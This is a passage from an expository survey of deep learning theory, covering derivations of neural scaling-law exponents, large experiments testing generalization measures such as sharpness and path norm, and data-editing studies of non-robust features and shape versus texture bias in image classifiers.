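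All three mechanisms produce power laws, so a power law in the loss doesn't show which one is responsible. It also doesn't show that the data contain a power law. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, cite experiments by Barkeshli and colleagues in which the loss followed a power law on random walks over graphs, although the data had no explicit power law. A better test is to predict the exponent from separate measurements.

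### Predicting an exponent from a text

Cagnetta and colleagues made such a prediction in February 2026. They considered networks with enough weights and compute that only the amount of text limits the loss. Their theory is that more text lowers the loss mainly by letting a network use tokens further back.

They first measured how strongly tokens at a distance n are related. For each pair of tokens, such as "once" and "time", they compared how often the second appears n places after the first with how often this would happen if the two were unrelated. The differences for all pairs form a matrix, and its largest singular value measures the strongest correlation at that distance. It falls roughly as n^(−κ). (They call this exponent β, but it is not the β in the loss formula.)

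A correlation estimated from D tokens has a random error of about 1/√D. A network can learn from a correlation only if it stands out from this noise, so n^(−κ) has to be larger than about 1/√D. Solving for n gives the greatest distance that is useful, which they call the prediction horizon:

n*(D) ∝ D^(1/(2κ)).

The other ingredient is the conditional entropy H_n, the lowest loss that any predictor could achieve from the previous n tokens alone. Longer contexts bring it down towards a limit H_∞, approximately as

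H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−γ).

If a network makes nearly perfect use of the tokens within its horizon, its loss is close to the conditional entropy at n*(D). Substituting the horizon into the entropy formula gives

L(D) − H_∞ ∝ (D^(1/(2κ)))^(−γ) = D^(−γ/(2κ)).

The predicted exponent is γ/(2κ), and it has no parameter that anyone can adjust to match the observed relation between loss and data.

Cagnetta and colleagues tested it on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They trained networks from scratch on different amounts of each dataset and fitted the exponent to the first few points of the resulting curve, then again with more points included. The ranges for the measured exponents are 95% confidence intervals.

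| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent κ | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted exponent γ/(2κ) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured, first 5 points | 0.177–0.195 | 0.132–0.155 |
| Measured, first 8 points | 0.173–0.185 | 0.147–0.161 |
| Measured, first 12 points | 0.149–0.175 | not available |

On TinyStories, ten times as much text should extend the horizon by a factor of 3.7 and cut the excess loss by 35%. The theory also correctly predicts that loss falls more slowly on WikiText. The measured exponent for TinyStories gradually falls as the fit includes larger training sets. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the horizon approaches the longest context the networks can process.

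Let L_n be a network's loss when it sees only n tokens of context. The theory also predicts that the curves of n^γ·L_n against D/n^(2κ) will coincide for all values of n, and for most of the networks they do. The LLaMA-style network trained on TinyStories is an exception. Its curves line up best with κ between 0.6 and 0.7, well below the measured 0.88. A κ of 0.65 would imply a loss exponent of 0.25, yet the network's loss is compatible with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy.

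The absence of free parameters also needs a qualification, because γ was estimated from the losses of trained networks at different context lengths. Counting token pairs gives κ, but γ can't be found by counting because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with length. Several architectures gave consistent values of γ, which supports treating it as a property of the text, but the central estimate for WikiText relies on only three points.

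The derivation assumes that networks learn to use the tokens within the horizon faster than the horizon grows. Cagnetta and colleagues found that this held for contexts of up to 12 tokens in one GPT-2-style network, but they expect it to fail for shallow networks. Their largest horizons were a few tens of tokens, whereas leading language models train on trillions of tokens and can read contexts of 100,000 or more. Correlations in WikiText decay at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, which is a reason for caution about longer horizons.

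Within these limits, the theory explains how quickly loss falls as the amount of text grows. It doesn't explain why one architecture has a lower loss than another on the same text, because both should have the same exponent but can differ in the constant that multiplies the power of D.

### The same exponents for every text?

Hoffmann and colleagues' data exponent, whether 0.28 or 0.37, is about twice what Cagnetta and colleagues predict for their texts. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that current large language models all have the same exponents because these hardly depend on the text. Their formula, published in June 2026, is

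L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L_0.

Here τ is the sum of the learning rates over all training steps, m is the width, ℓ is the depth, and L_0 is the loss that scaling cannot remove. The width term comes from superposition. They propose that the depth term arises because many layers do similar work and average out each other's errors. The exponent of 1/3 comes from softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. As the predictions become more confident, the gradients shrink, which slows training to this rate.

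The familiar scaling law follows from these terms. A transformer has about 12m²ℓ weights, so if width and depth grow in proportion, N grows as the cube of the width. Both architectural terms then fall as N^(−1/3). When training uses each token only once, τ is roughly proportional to D, so the data term falls as D^(−1/3).

The evidence is strongest for training time. Liu and Gore fitted the exponent freely for four models from Pythia, a public family of language models, and got values between 0.31 and 0.37. The exponents in Besiroglu and colleagues' re-analysis, 0.348 and 0.366 with standard errors of 0.02, are also compatible with 1/3. The evidence for width and depth is weaker. Liu and Gore fitted three coefficients to only six Pythia models, and they acknowledge that the result is less conclusive. They also held the exponents at their theoretical values, and Mlodozeniec and Frei found that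 a good fit of this kind does not rule out other exponents.

Liu and Gore suggest that both theories may be right at different stages of training. The exponent would depend on the text early on, when predictions are spread over many tokens, and on softmax later, when predictions are sharply peaked. The measured exponents may also differ partly because they were fitted differently. Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent describes the loss above E, while Cagnetta and colleagues fitted a straight line to the loss on logarithmic axes, apparently without subtracting a constant. Leaving in a positive constant makes the slope shallower. A direct test would be to train one architecture on much larger amounts of two texts with different values of γ/(2κ). If Liu and Gore are right, both exponents should approach 1/3.

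### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues argued in April 2026 that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging. They call it learning mechanics, because they expect it to resemble the branches of physics that describe motion. They give five lines of evidence:

- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. A deep linear network is one without the nonlinear function in each unit. From suitable starting weights, it learns the strongest relations between inputs and outputs first, at times that theorists can calculate.
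- Networks become simpler to describe as their width goes to infinity. Depending on how the output is scaled, the internal features either stay almost fixed during training, which is called the lazy regime, or adapt to the data, which is called the rich regime. The lazy regime is easier to analyse, but theories based on it often overestimate how much data real networks need.
- Simple formulas describe some overall measurements, including the loss. Another example is sharpness, here the largest curvature of the loss. When every step of gradient descent uses the whole training set, sharpness tends to rise to about 2/η and stay there, where η is the learning rate.
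- Theory can separate the effects of some hyperparameters. With a scheme called μP for scaling the starting weights and learning rates, the best base learning rate stays nearly the same as networks get wider, so engineers can tune a small network and reuse the setting on a large one.
- Different networks often behave alike. Convolutional networks and transformers classify images about equally well when they have the same compute, data and training recipe.

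The 2/η result is an example of what they mean by mechanics. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature s, the loss is about ½sw², where w is the distance from the bottom. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w by (1 − ηs). If s is larger than 2/η, each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last. Theorists have since shown how these growing oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions, but they can't yet explain quantitatively why sharpness rises in the first place in realistic networks.

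The work on hyperparameters is the most useful for comparing networks. Under the standard scheme, the best learning rate falls as width increases, so comparing a narrow and a wide network trained at the same learning rate mixes the effect of width with the effect of tuning. μP largely removes this confounder.

Simon and colleagues restrict the theory to coarse averages over many weights and examples, and to typical behavior instead of worst-case guarantees. They don't expect it to describe every weight or explain what individual features mean, and they warn that most overall measurements follow no simple law. They propose that the decisive test for a theory of scaling laws is whether it can predict the exponents in advance. They cite work by Cagnetta and colleagues as progress, but say no theory can yet do this reliably across realistic settings.

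Simon and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that decades of work have produced no theory. They reply that the most informative phenomena are recent, experiments are cheap, and many more researchers are now involved. They concede that a full account of large language models is a long way off, but argue that partial theories such as μP are already useful. Some critics say a theory of weights and gradients would miss a model's high-level behavior, which is what matters. Simon and colleagues answer that deep learning needs several levels of study, much as physics, biology and psychology coexist. Others expect AI to understand itself before people do. Simon and colleagues reply that theory can make a difference in the near term and that breakthroughs will probably come from people working with AI, though that forecast could easily be wrong. They add that a theory people can understand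 would help them oversee AI, whoever discovers it.

The most serious objection is that there may be no short theory of why networks do well on natural images and text. Networks succeed by finding structure in this data, and Simon and colleagues accept that nobody has yet found a simple description of that structure. They give the example that nobody can write a formula that tells cats from dogs by their pixels, which is why people train networks to do it. Simple laws for the average loss don't refute the objection, because averaging can hide the details that make one network better than another. Simon and colleagues reply that the field needs a theory of data as well as a theory of learning, but this mostly accepts the objection rather than answering it.

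The best evidence against the sceptics is that Cagnetta and colleagues predicted an exponent for each text from two numbers, without a full description of the language. But if two architectures have the same exponents, any difference in their loss at a given size and amount of data comes from the coefficients, which researchers still obtain by fitting. Liu and Gore acknowledge that they don't know exactly how the training-time coefficient depends on the data, and they propose measuring the coefficients while varying the data and architecture.

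## Experiments comparing thousands of trained networks

The quantities in a generalization bound, such as the size of the weights, might rank networks correctly even when the bound is too loose to predict a network's error. Researchers test this by training many networks and comparing them.

Jiang and colleagues tested 40 complexity measures, some taken from generalization bounds and others suggested by earlier experiments. Later work builds on this study.

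### One network for every combination of settings

The experiment used small convolutional networks, which scan an image for local patterns, trained on CIFAR-10. Each of seven hyperparameters had three values. For instance, the depth was 2, 4 or 8 blocks of layers, and the batch size was 32, 64 or 128. Training one network for every combination gave 3^7 = 2,187 networks. Repeat runs and a second dataset of house-number photographs brought the total to more than 10,000.

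Jiang and colleagues stopped training each network when its loss on the training images reached 0.01. By then, almost every network classified more than 99% of those images correctly. If they had trained every network for a fixed number of steps instead, some would have fitted the training images more closely than others, and the training loss alone would have predicted much of the gap. They also did not use data augmentation, because networks trained on altered images often fail to reach a loss of 0.01.

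### Three ways to score a measure

The simplest score is Kendall's τ, the average over all pairs of networks of

sign(μ₁ − μ₂) · sign(g₁ − g₂),

where μ is the complexity measure and g is the generalization gap. A pair contributes +1 if the network with the higher measure also has the larger gap, and −1 if it has the smaller gap. A τ of 1 means that the two rankings agree perfectly, 0 means that they are unrelated, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2.

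A measure can have a respectable τ without explaining much. Deeper networks in this experiment usually had smaller gaps. Jiang and colleagues considered a measure that ranks networks by depth and orders networks of equal depth randomly. Its τ would be 0.362, which corresponds to about 68% of pairs in the right order, although it contains no information about the other six hyperparameters.

They therefore introduced a granulated score, Ψ. To calculate it, they took three networks that differed only in learning rate, computed τ among those three, and averaged the result over all 729 such groups. They did the same for the other six hyperparameters, then averaged the seven results to get Ψ. The depth measure scores about zero for six of the seven hyperparameters, so its Ψ can't be much more than 1/7, or 0.14, and it was in fact 0.11.

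The last score comes from a conditional-independence test:

K(μ) = min over S of I(V_μ; V_g | S) / H(V_g | S).

V_μ records which network in a pair has the higher measure, and V_g records which has the larger gap. S is a set of at most two hyperparameters whose values are given for both networks. H is the uncertainty about V_g that remains once those values are known, and I is the part of that uncertainty that V_μ removes. K lies between 0 and 1, and a value close to 0 means that one or two hyperparameters could account for the whole correlation between the measure and the gap.

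### Which measures did well

The table compares four of the measures with a benchmark:

- The spectral measure comes from a bound that multiplies together the largest factors by which the layers can stretch their inputs.
- The path norm multiplies the squared weights along every route from input to output, adds up the products and takes the square root. The tiny network b · max(0, a·x) has only one route, so its path norm is |a·b|. This is 1 both for weights of 1 and 1 and for weights of 10 and 0.1.
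- Magnitude-aware sharpness depends on how far the weights can move in the worst direction, relative to their own size, before training error reaches 10%. The less they can move, the sharper the network.
- The noisy oracle is the true gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. No real measure could use it, but it shows what a good score looks like.

| Measure | τ | Ψ | Score for depth | Score for learning rate | K |
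|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 | −0.909 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Spectral measure | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.908 | −0.665 | 0.036 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.934 | 0.049 | 0.024 |
| Magnitude-aware sharpness | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.824 | 0.762 | 0.054 |
| Noisy oracle | 0.714 | 0.487 | 0.717 | 0.536 | 0.164 |

The spectral measure has a negative score for all seven hyperparameters. Networks with higher values of the measure tended to have smaller gaps, the opposite of what the bound implies. The measure still has the second-highest K of the four because K does not depend on the direction of a relation.

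Magnitude-aware sharpness did best. Its Ψ is slightly above the noisy oracle's, but its τ is well below, so it is better at ranking networks that differ in one setting than networks that differ in several.

### Why a high score doesn't establish a cause

Jiang and colleagues chose the hyperparameters, so their design shows how each one affects the gap, at least in small image classifiers. They only observed the complexity measures, which changed along with the gap whenever a hyperparameter changed. Ψ removes confounding by the six hyperparameters that stay fixed within a group, but the one that varies can still be a confounder. In the invented example of twenty networks, weight norm would get a perfect score for learning rate without affecting the error.

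The conditional-independence test has a similar limit. It can't hold all seven hyperparameters fixed, because no variation would be left to analyse, and the amount of computation required meant it could hold only two fixed at a time. It also assumes that hyperparameters affect the gap only through some complexity measure. Jiang and colleagues describe Ψ as only a small step towards establishing causes.

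For learning rate, ranking networks by the hyperparameter itself, with higher rates expected to give smaller gaps, scores 0.733, while ranking them by sharpness scores 0.762. For weight decay, the corresponding scores are 0.735 and 0.741. These results could arise because the hyperparameters reduce the gap by reducing sharpness, or because they reduce both separately. For dropout, the hyperparameter scores 0.969 and sharpness only 0.148, so most of dropout's benefit seems to come from something other than reduced sharpness.

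A more direct test would add the measure to the loss, so that training reduces it. Jiang and colleagues decided against this because a failure would be hard to interpret. The extra term might make training harder, or ordinary gradient descent might already be reducing the measure. A success would also be ambiguous, since a new training procedure changes more than one property of the network.

### Judging measures by their worst case

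An average can hide complete failures. The path norm's Ψ of 0.311, for example, is an average that includes 0.934 for depth and 0.049 for learning rate. Dziugaite and colleagues argue that a theory should be judged by its weakest prediction, and they tested 24 measures on that basis.

They trained ten networks from different seeds at each of 1,000 settings, which combined five learning rates, five depths, five widths, four training-set sizes and two datasets. They then compared settings that differed in one respect, such as a depth of two blocks against three. Each comparison gave 100 pairs of networks, one from each setting, but they discarded pairs whose gaps were too close to tell apart with a test set of 10,000 images. The sign-error is the share of the remaining pairs that a measure puts in the wrong order, and the robust sign-error is the highest sign-error in any comparison.

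It was 100% for all 24 measures. Each one had at least one comparison in which it put every pair in the wrong order. This is a harsh standard, and Dziugaite and colleagues treat the result as a starting point for finding out where measures fail:

- Most measures correctly predicted that more training data would shrink the gap. A few measures based on weight norms sometimes rose with more data, mostly in shallow, narrow networks.
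- One PAC-Bayes measure did well when depth went from three blocks to four and failed completely when it went from four to five. Almost all its failures on depth came from CIFAR-10.
- Only 328 of the 4,000 comparisons of width survived the noise filter. Width hardly affected the gap in these networks, so a study without such a filter would partly be scoring measures on noise.

A formula containing all the causes of the gap would stay accurate under every intervention on them, so one clear failure shows that a measure is not the whole explanation. The measure may still be part of the explanation, because a change in depth could shrink the gap by lowering the measure and also enlarge it in some other way.

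Dziugaite and colleagues also point out that the best explanation can depend on the range of cases it has to cover. A linear classifier with far more training examples than inputs generalizes well because its class has a small VC dimension. VC dimension can't explain why its performance stays the same as the number of inputs grows, if it does, but a wide margin between the two groups of examples may.

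### Sharpness in modern networks

The 24 measures did not include worst-case sharpness, the best performer in the earlier study. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested it on larger networks, including transformers. They used adaptive sharpness, the largest value of

L(w + δ) − L(w)  with |δᵢ| ≤ ρ|wᵢ| for every weight,

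where L is the loss on a small batch of training examples and ρ is a small fraction. Because each weight moves in proportion to its own size, the rescaling trick of Dinh and colleagues doesn't affect the result. If both weights of the tiny network grow by 10%, an input of 1 gives 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 in the version with weights of 1 and 1, and 11 × 0.11 = 1.21 in the version with 10 and 0.1.

They began with three collections of networks that other researchers had trained:

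- The test errors of 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. Their correlation with sharpness was near zero or negative.
- The second collection came from CLIP, a model trained on a much larger set of images, which the original team had trained further on ImageNet with many different settings. Among 72 such networks, the flatter ones consistently did worse on unusual images such as sketches.
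- Fifty copies of the language model BERT differed only in the random seed of their final training. On one test their error rates ranged from 45% to 95%, yet no correlation between sharpness and error exceeded 0.04.

Andriushchenko and colleagues then trained 200 convolutional networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, under conditions closer to those of the earlier studies. Sharpness did predict error among convolutional networks with the same data augmentation, but across all the convolutional networks, τ was 0.30 for one version of sharpness and −0.36 for another. Among the transformers, sharpness had no strong positive correlation with error, even when the data augmentation was the same.

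The likely reason is that higher learning rates led to lower sharpness in both kinds of network. A high learning rate often helps when training starts from random weights, so flat networks tend to do well in that case. In the CLIP experiment, a high learning rate did harm because large steps destroyed useful features the model had learned from its original data, and flat networks did worse on unusual images. The learning rate thus behaves like a confounder, and the correlation between sharpness and error changes sign depending on whether a high learning rate helps or harms. Andriushchenko and colleagues add that batch size, momentum and weight decay act partly like the learning rate, by changing the amount of noise in gradient descent. Good scores on several of these hyperparameters are therefore not independent evidence for sharpness.

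They also show in a simple model that the right definition of sharpness depends on the data. The model is a linear predictor in which each coefficient is the product of two weights. With suitable scaling, sharpness averaged over random changes equals the sum of the absolute coefficients, while worst-case sharpness equals the largest one. For the coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0), both are 1. For (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), average sharpness is 2 and worst-case sharpness is 0.5, so the two definitions rank the sets in opposite order. Average sharpness is the better guide if only a few inputs matter in the real data, and worst-case sharpness is better if all of them matter a little.

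A measure may also work only for networks trained in one way. In *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) studied a classical statistic that combines the curvature of the loss with the variation of the gradient between examples. A sharp direction adds little to this statistic if the gradients along it barely vary. They derived it to estimate the gap in networks close to the lazy regime, where internal features hardly change during training. In more than 5,000 networks with 12 architectures, it correlated well with the gap near that regime, but the correlation disappeared outside it. They judged closeness to the regime mainly by the ratio of weights to training examples, which they acknowledge is a rough guide. Still, they say in advance where their measure should work, as Gastpar and colleagues recommend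 for bounds.

### Small changes in training that reverse a measure

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, tested for the opposite failure, in which a measure changes even though the error hardly does. They made changes to training that hardly affect the error, and they call a measure fragile if it changes anyway.

One test used the path norm of a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, trained on different numbers of small pictures of clothing. The test compared two optimizers, gradient descent with momentum (which carries over part of each step into the next) and Adam (which adjusts the step size for each weight).

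| Optimizer | Learning rate | Path norm as the training set grows |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 0.01 | Starts near 100,000 and falls steadily |
| Adam | 0.01 | Near 0.1, with rises and falls |
| Adam | 0.001 | Starts between 100,000 and 1,000,000 and falls by a factor of about 10,000 |

The test error hardly differed between the three. Changing the learning rate also reversed the path norm's response to wrong labels. With momentum and a learning rate of 0.001, the norm fell as Zhang and Louis corrupted more labels, but with a learning rate of 0.1 it rose. In the earlier study by Jiang and colleagues, the path norm had a positive score for every hyperparameter, although its score for learning rate was close to zero.

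A theorem in the same paper supports this point without relying on similar error rates. In some networks with normalization layers, multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change the output. For these networks, Zhang and Louis proved that training with a fixed learning rate and weight decay produces the same function at every step as training with an exponentially growing learning rate and a suitably adjusted weight decay. The weights in the second run grow relative to those in the first. At 0.05% per step, they are about 150 times as large after 10,000 steps. Any measure that depends on the overall size of the weights grows too, even though both runs have the same error.

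Stability alone is not enough, however. The number of weights is perfectly stable under these changes, yet it had a negative Ψ. Zhang and Louis therefore also checked whether measures respond to things that do affect the error. They chose a PAC-Bayes measure with a good reputation, which is roughly

√((‖w‖²/4σ² + ln(n/δ) + 10)/n),

where ‖w‖² is the squared weight norm, σ is the amount of noise the weights tolerate, and n and δ are as in the PAC-Bayes theorem. It was less sensitive to the optimizer than the path norm. But when they trained the same architecture on handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, its values were almost identical for all three, although the digits are much easier to classify than the CIFAR-10 photographs.

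A function-space measure, which depends on the function a network computes and not on its particular weights, did distinguish the three datasets. This one uses the probability that randomly chosen weights fit the training set. If P is the prior over weights and Q is P restricted to weights that fit, KL(Q‖P) is exactly the logarithm of 1 divided by this probability, so the PAC-Bayes theorem turns the probability into a bound on test error. Fewer random networks fit a harder dataset, so its bound is higher. On two-class versions of the datasets, the bound ranked them correctly by difficulty, stayed close to the actual error, and fell at about the right rate as the training set grew.

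This measure explains differences between datasets, but it can't explain why one training procedure works better than another, because it doesn't depend on the optimizer or the learning rate. For the same reason, it was certain to pass the stability test. Zhang and Louis calculated it with a Gaussian process, which approximates infinitely wide networks and leaves out feature learning. They acknowledge these limits and offer the measure as a baseline.

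They also applied their approach to compression bounds like those behind Wilson's account of generalization. In the bound they examined, the complexity term barely changed as the training set grew, while the compressed network's training error was large and rose towards its test error. They conclude that the bound is tight mainly because this training error is already high, so the bound may reveal more about the compression scheme than about why the original network generalizes.

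One objection is that a good measure should respond to the optimizer, because different optimizers can find different functions. Zhang and Louis agree that it should when the functions differ in a way that matters, but they criticize measures that change by orders of magnitude while test error stays almost the same.

### Sharpness and complexity as a pair

In all these tests, each measure was a single number per network. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues argue in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) that this may be part of the problem. PAC-Bayes theory suggests that both sharpness and complexity (in their usage, the size of the weights or of the function) affect the gap. Jiang and colleagues had combined the two in a fixed formula and got Ψ scores of only 0.360 and 0.398. Cheng and colleagues kept them separate and tested a weaker prediction, that a network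 has a smaller gap than another if both its sharpness and its complexity are lower.

They call two networks a candidate pair if one is lower on both measures. The pair is contradictory if that network nevertheless has the larger gap. The Pareto contradiction rate is the number of contradictory pairs divided by the number of candidate pairs. These invented numbers for four networks show how it works:

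| Network | Gap | Sharpness | Complexity, version 1 | Complexity, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.8 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 0.9 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

With version 1 of complexity, A is lower than C and D on both measures, and B is lower than C on both. In all three pairs, the lower network has the smaller gap, so no pairs are contradictory and the rate is 0%. With version 2, D is lower than B and C on both measures, and B is lower than C on both. D has the largest gap, so two of the three pairs are contradictory and the rate is 66.7%. Random guessing would give about 50%.

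Cheng and colleagues tested sixteen combinations of four sharpness and four complexity measures on twelve collections of 24 to 58 networks. The networks in each collection shared an architecture, dataset and optimizer. The results depended heavily on the size of the weight changes used to measure sharpness. For ResNet-18 networks without batch normalization (a step that standardises the activity in each layer), they paired the weight norm with the usual kind of sharpness, which considers only infinitesimal changes to the weights. The contradiction rate was 49.5%, no better than chance. The rate fell to 3.4% when they instead measured sharpness by adding random noise to each weight, with a standard deviation of half the weight's size.

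Their most reliable complexity measure was the function norm, the overall size of a network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs after subtracting the average over the classes for each input. Rewriting the weights can't change it unless the outputs also change. Its advantage was clearest when they pooled networks from several collections. These are the contradiction rates with sharpness measured over the larger changes:

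| Networks pooled | Function norm | Weight norm |
|---|---|---|
| Four architectures | 2.1% | 29.9% |
| Four architectures, two optimizers | 6.6% | 27.0% |
| Six architectures, two datasets | 2.7% | 30.7% |

The approach failed on WideResNet, a wider convolutional network, when it had no batch normalization. The function norm and large-scale sharpness gave a rate of 31.3%, and the best of all sixteen combinations gave 27.7%. Cheng and colleagues don't know whether better measures would solve this or whether some other factor is missing.

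Much of the improvement from combining the two measures comes from leaving out the harder pairs, because the calculation ignores every pair in which one network is sharper and the other more complex. In one collection, sharpness alone put 21.2% of pairs in the wrong order and the function norm alone 24.1%, while together they had a contradiction rate of 2.8%. If the two measures' errors were independent, ignoring the pairs on which they disagree would by itself lower the error rate to about 8%.

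Cheng and colleagues also define the gap by loss rather than error rate, which favours the function norm. Suppose a network with two possible answers misclassifies an image, scoring the wrong answer 2 points above the right one. The loss is ln(1 + e²), or about 2.1. Doubling all the network's outputs raises the loss to about 4.0 without changing any answers. Training loss is already close to zero, so the gap grows along with the function norm. The function norm may therefore be better at predicting how confident a network is in its mistakes than how many mistakes it makes.

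Zhang and Louis reach different conclusions from Cheng and colleagues about how well measures work, but both papers agree that measures computed from the size of the weights can work within one training procedure but often fail across several, and that measures of the function a network computes are more stable. Both papers leave open whether the measures reflect causes. Zhang and Louis say this is hard to tell without understanding fragility, and Cheng and colleagues distinguish explaining the gap from finding something useful to penalise during training. For instance, weight decay often improves performance, even though the weight norm is an unreliable guide to which of two networks has the smaller gap.

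## Experiments that change the training data

Researchers have much more control over the training data than over a complexity measure, which they can rarely change without changing something else about the network. They can edit the images, leave out chosen examples or swap one dataset for another, then retrain with the same settings and see how performance changes.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

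An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that people don't notice, but a network misclassifies it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that these alterations work because they change patterns that people can't see but that do predict the label.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is also robust if the average stays positive after an adversary makes the worst possible small change to every image. A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust.

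To find out whether non-robust features contribute to ordinary accuracy, they built a training set in which nothing else was any help:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a target class, such as cat.
2. Alter the image slightly until an ordinary trained network classifies it as a cat.
3. Put the altered image in the new training set with the label "cat".

The altered dog still looks like a dog, so the new labels look wrong to people. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues trained new networks on such images and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels. In one version, they chose the target class at random for each image, so the label had almost no relation to what people can see in the image. In the other, they used a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog as a cat. A network that learned the visible appearance of dogs from this second set would label dogs as cats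 and so misclassify the ordinary photographs.

| Training set | CIFAR-10, ordinary test images | Restricted ImageNet, ordinary test images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would classify 10% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly. The networks must therefore have learned something from the alterations that also occurs in unaltered photographs.

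They also used a network trained to resist adversarial changes to build a training set that contained mainly the features this network used. Ordinary training on that set produced a classifier with good accuracy and substantial resistance to adversarial changes. When they built the set with an ordinary network instead, the new classifier was accurate but had almost no resistance. The results were the same when the new classifier had a different architecture, which makes it unlikely that the training images encoded the first network's weights.

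One objection is that the alterations might slightly change visible features too. Gabriel Goh measured this leakage in the random-target set and found that it could account for a small amount of accuracy. The objection is weaker for the fixed-target result, because the visible features in that set mostly point to the wrong class.

The experiment shows that a network can do much better than guessing with non-robust features alone. It doesn't show how much of a normal network's 95.3% accuracy depends on them, since ordinary photographs contain both robust and non-robust features, and either kind might be enough to classify a given image. Non-robust features also don't explain every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes a second type, adversarial bugs, which exploit blind spots in one set of weights and don't use these features directly.

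Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues conclude that people can't expect explanations that are both meaningful to them and faithful to the network as long as networks rely on non-robust features. This may be too pessimistic. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of meaningful ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. An explanation that pointed to the whiskers would make sense to people, even if it left out how easily an adversary can disturb the network's response to them.

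### Shape or texture

A related dispute concerns cues that people can see. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether convolutional networks (CNNs) recognise objects by shape or by surface texture. They first showed people and networks silhouettes and line drawings, which have little or no texture, and the networks did much worse than people. But networks often fail on images that differ from their training data, so the lack of texture may not have caused this result.

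They therefore made 1,280 images with conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, using a technique that transfers the style of one picture to another. The score counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The four networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%, with the widely used ResNet-50 at 22.1%. The formula ignores all other answers, so it doesn't measure how often a network recognised neither cue.

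Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless for telling the classes apart. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%, so the ordinary ResNet-50's low shape bias was not a fixed property of its architecture.

They also trained restricted networks that combine evidence from small patches of an image and can't use the arrangement of the patches. The next table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right class is among a network's five best guesses.

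| Network | Trained and tested on ordinary ImageNet | Trained and tested on repainted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| Patches of 33 × 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| Patches of 9 × 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |

Tiny patches are thus enough for much of the performance on ordinary ImageNet. This doesn't prove that a full ResNet-50 works the same way, but it explains why training might not lead it to use overall shape.

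A ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary and repainted photographs, then trained further on ordinary ones, reached a top-1 accuracy of 76.72%, compared with 76.13% for the standard version. It was also better at locating objects. Geirhos and colleagues attribute these improvements to shape-based features, but repainting also makes the training images more varied, which could help in other ways. Mummadi and colleagues later found that repainting may make networks more robust whether or not their shape bias increases.

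Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, criticised the conflict images. The texture pictures also contained colour and bits of shape, and the style transfer spread texture over the background as well as the object, which strengthened the signal for the texture class. The people in the original study answered by clicking silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

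Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead. They cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a 3 × 3 grid to disrupt global shape and a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. The table shows accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

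| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy without local shape than without texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias.

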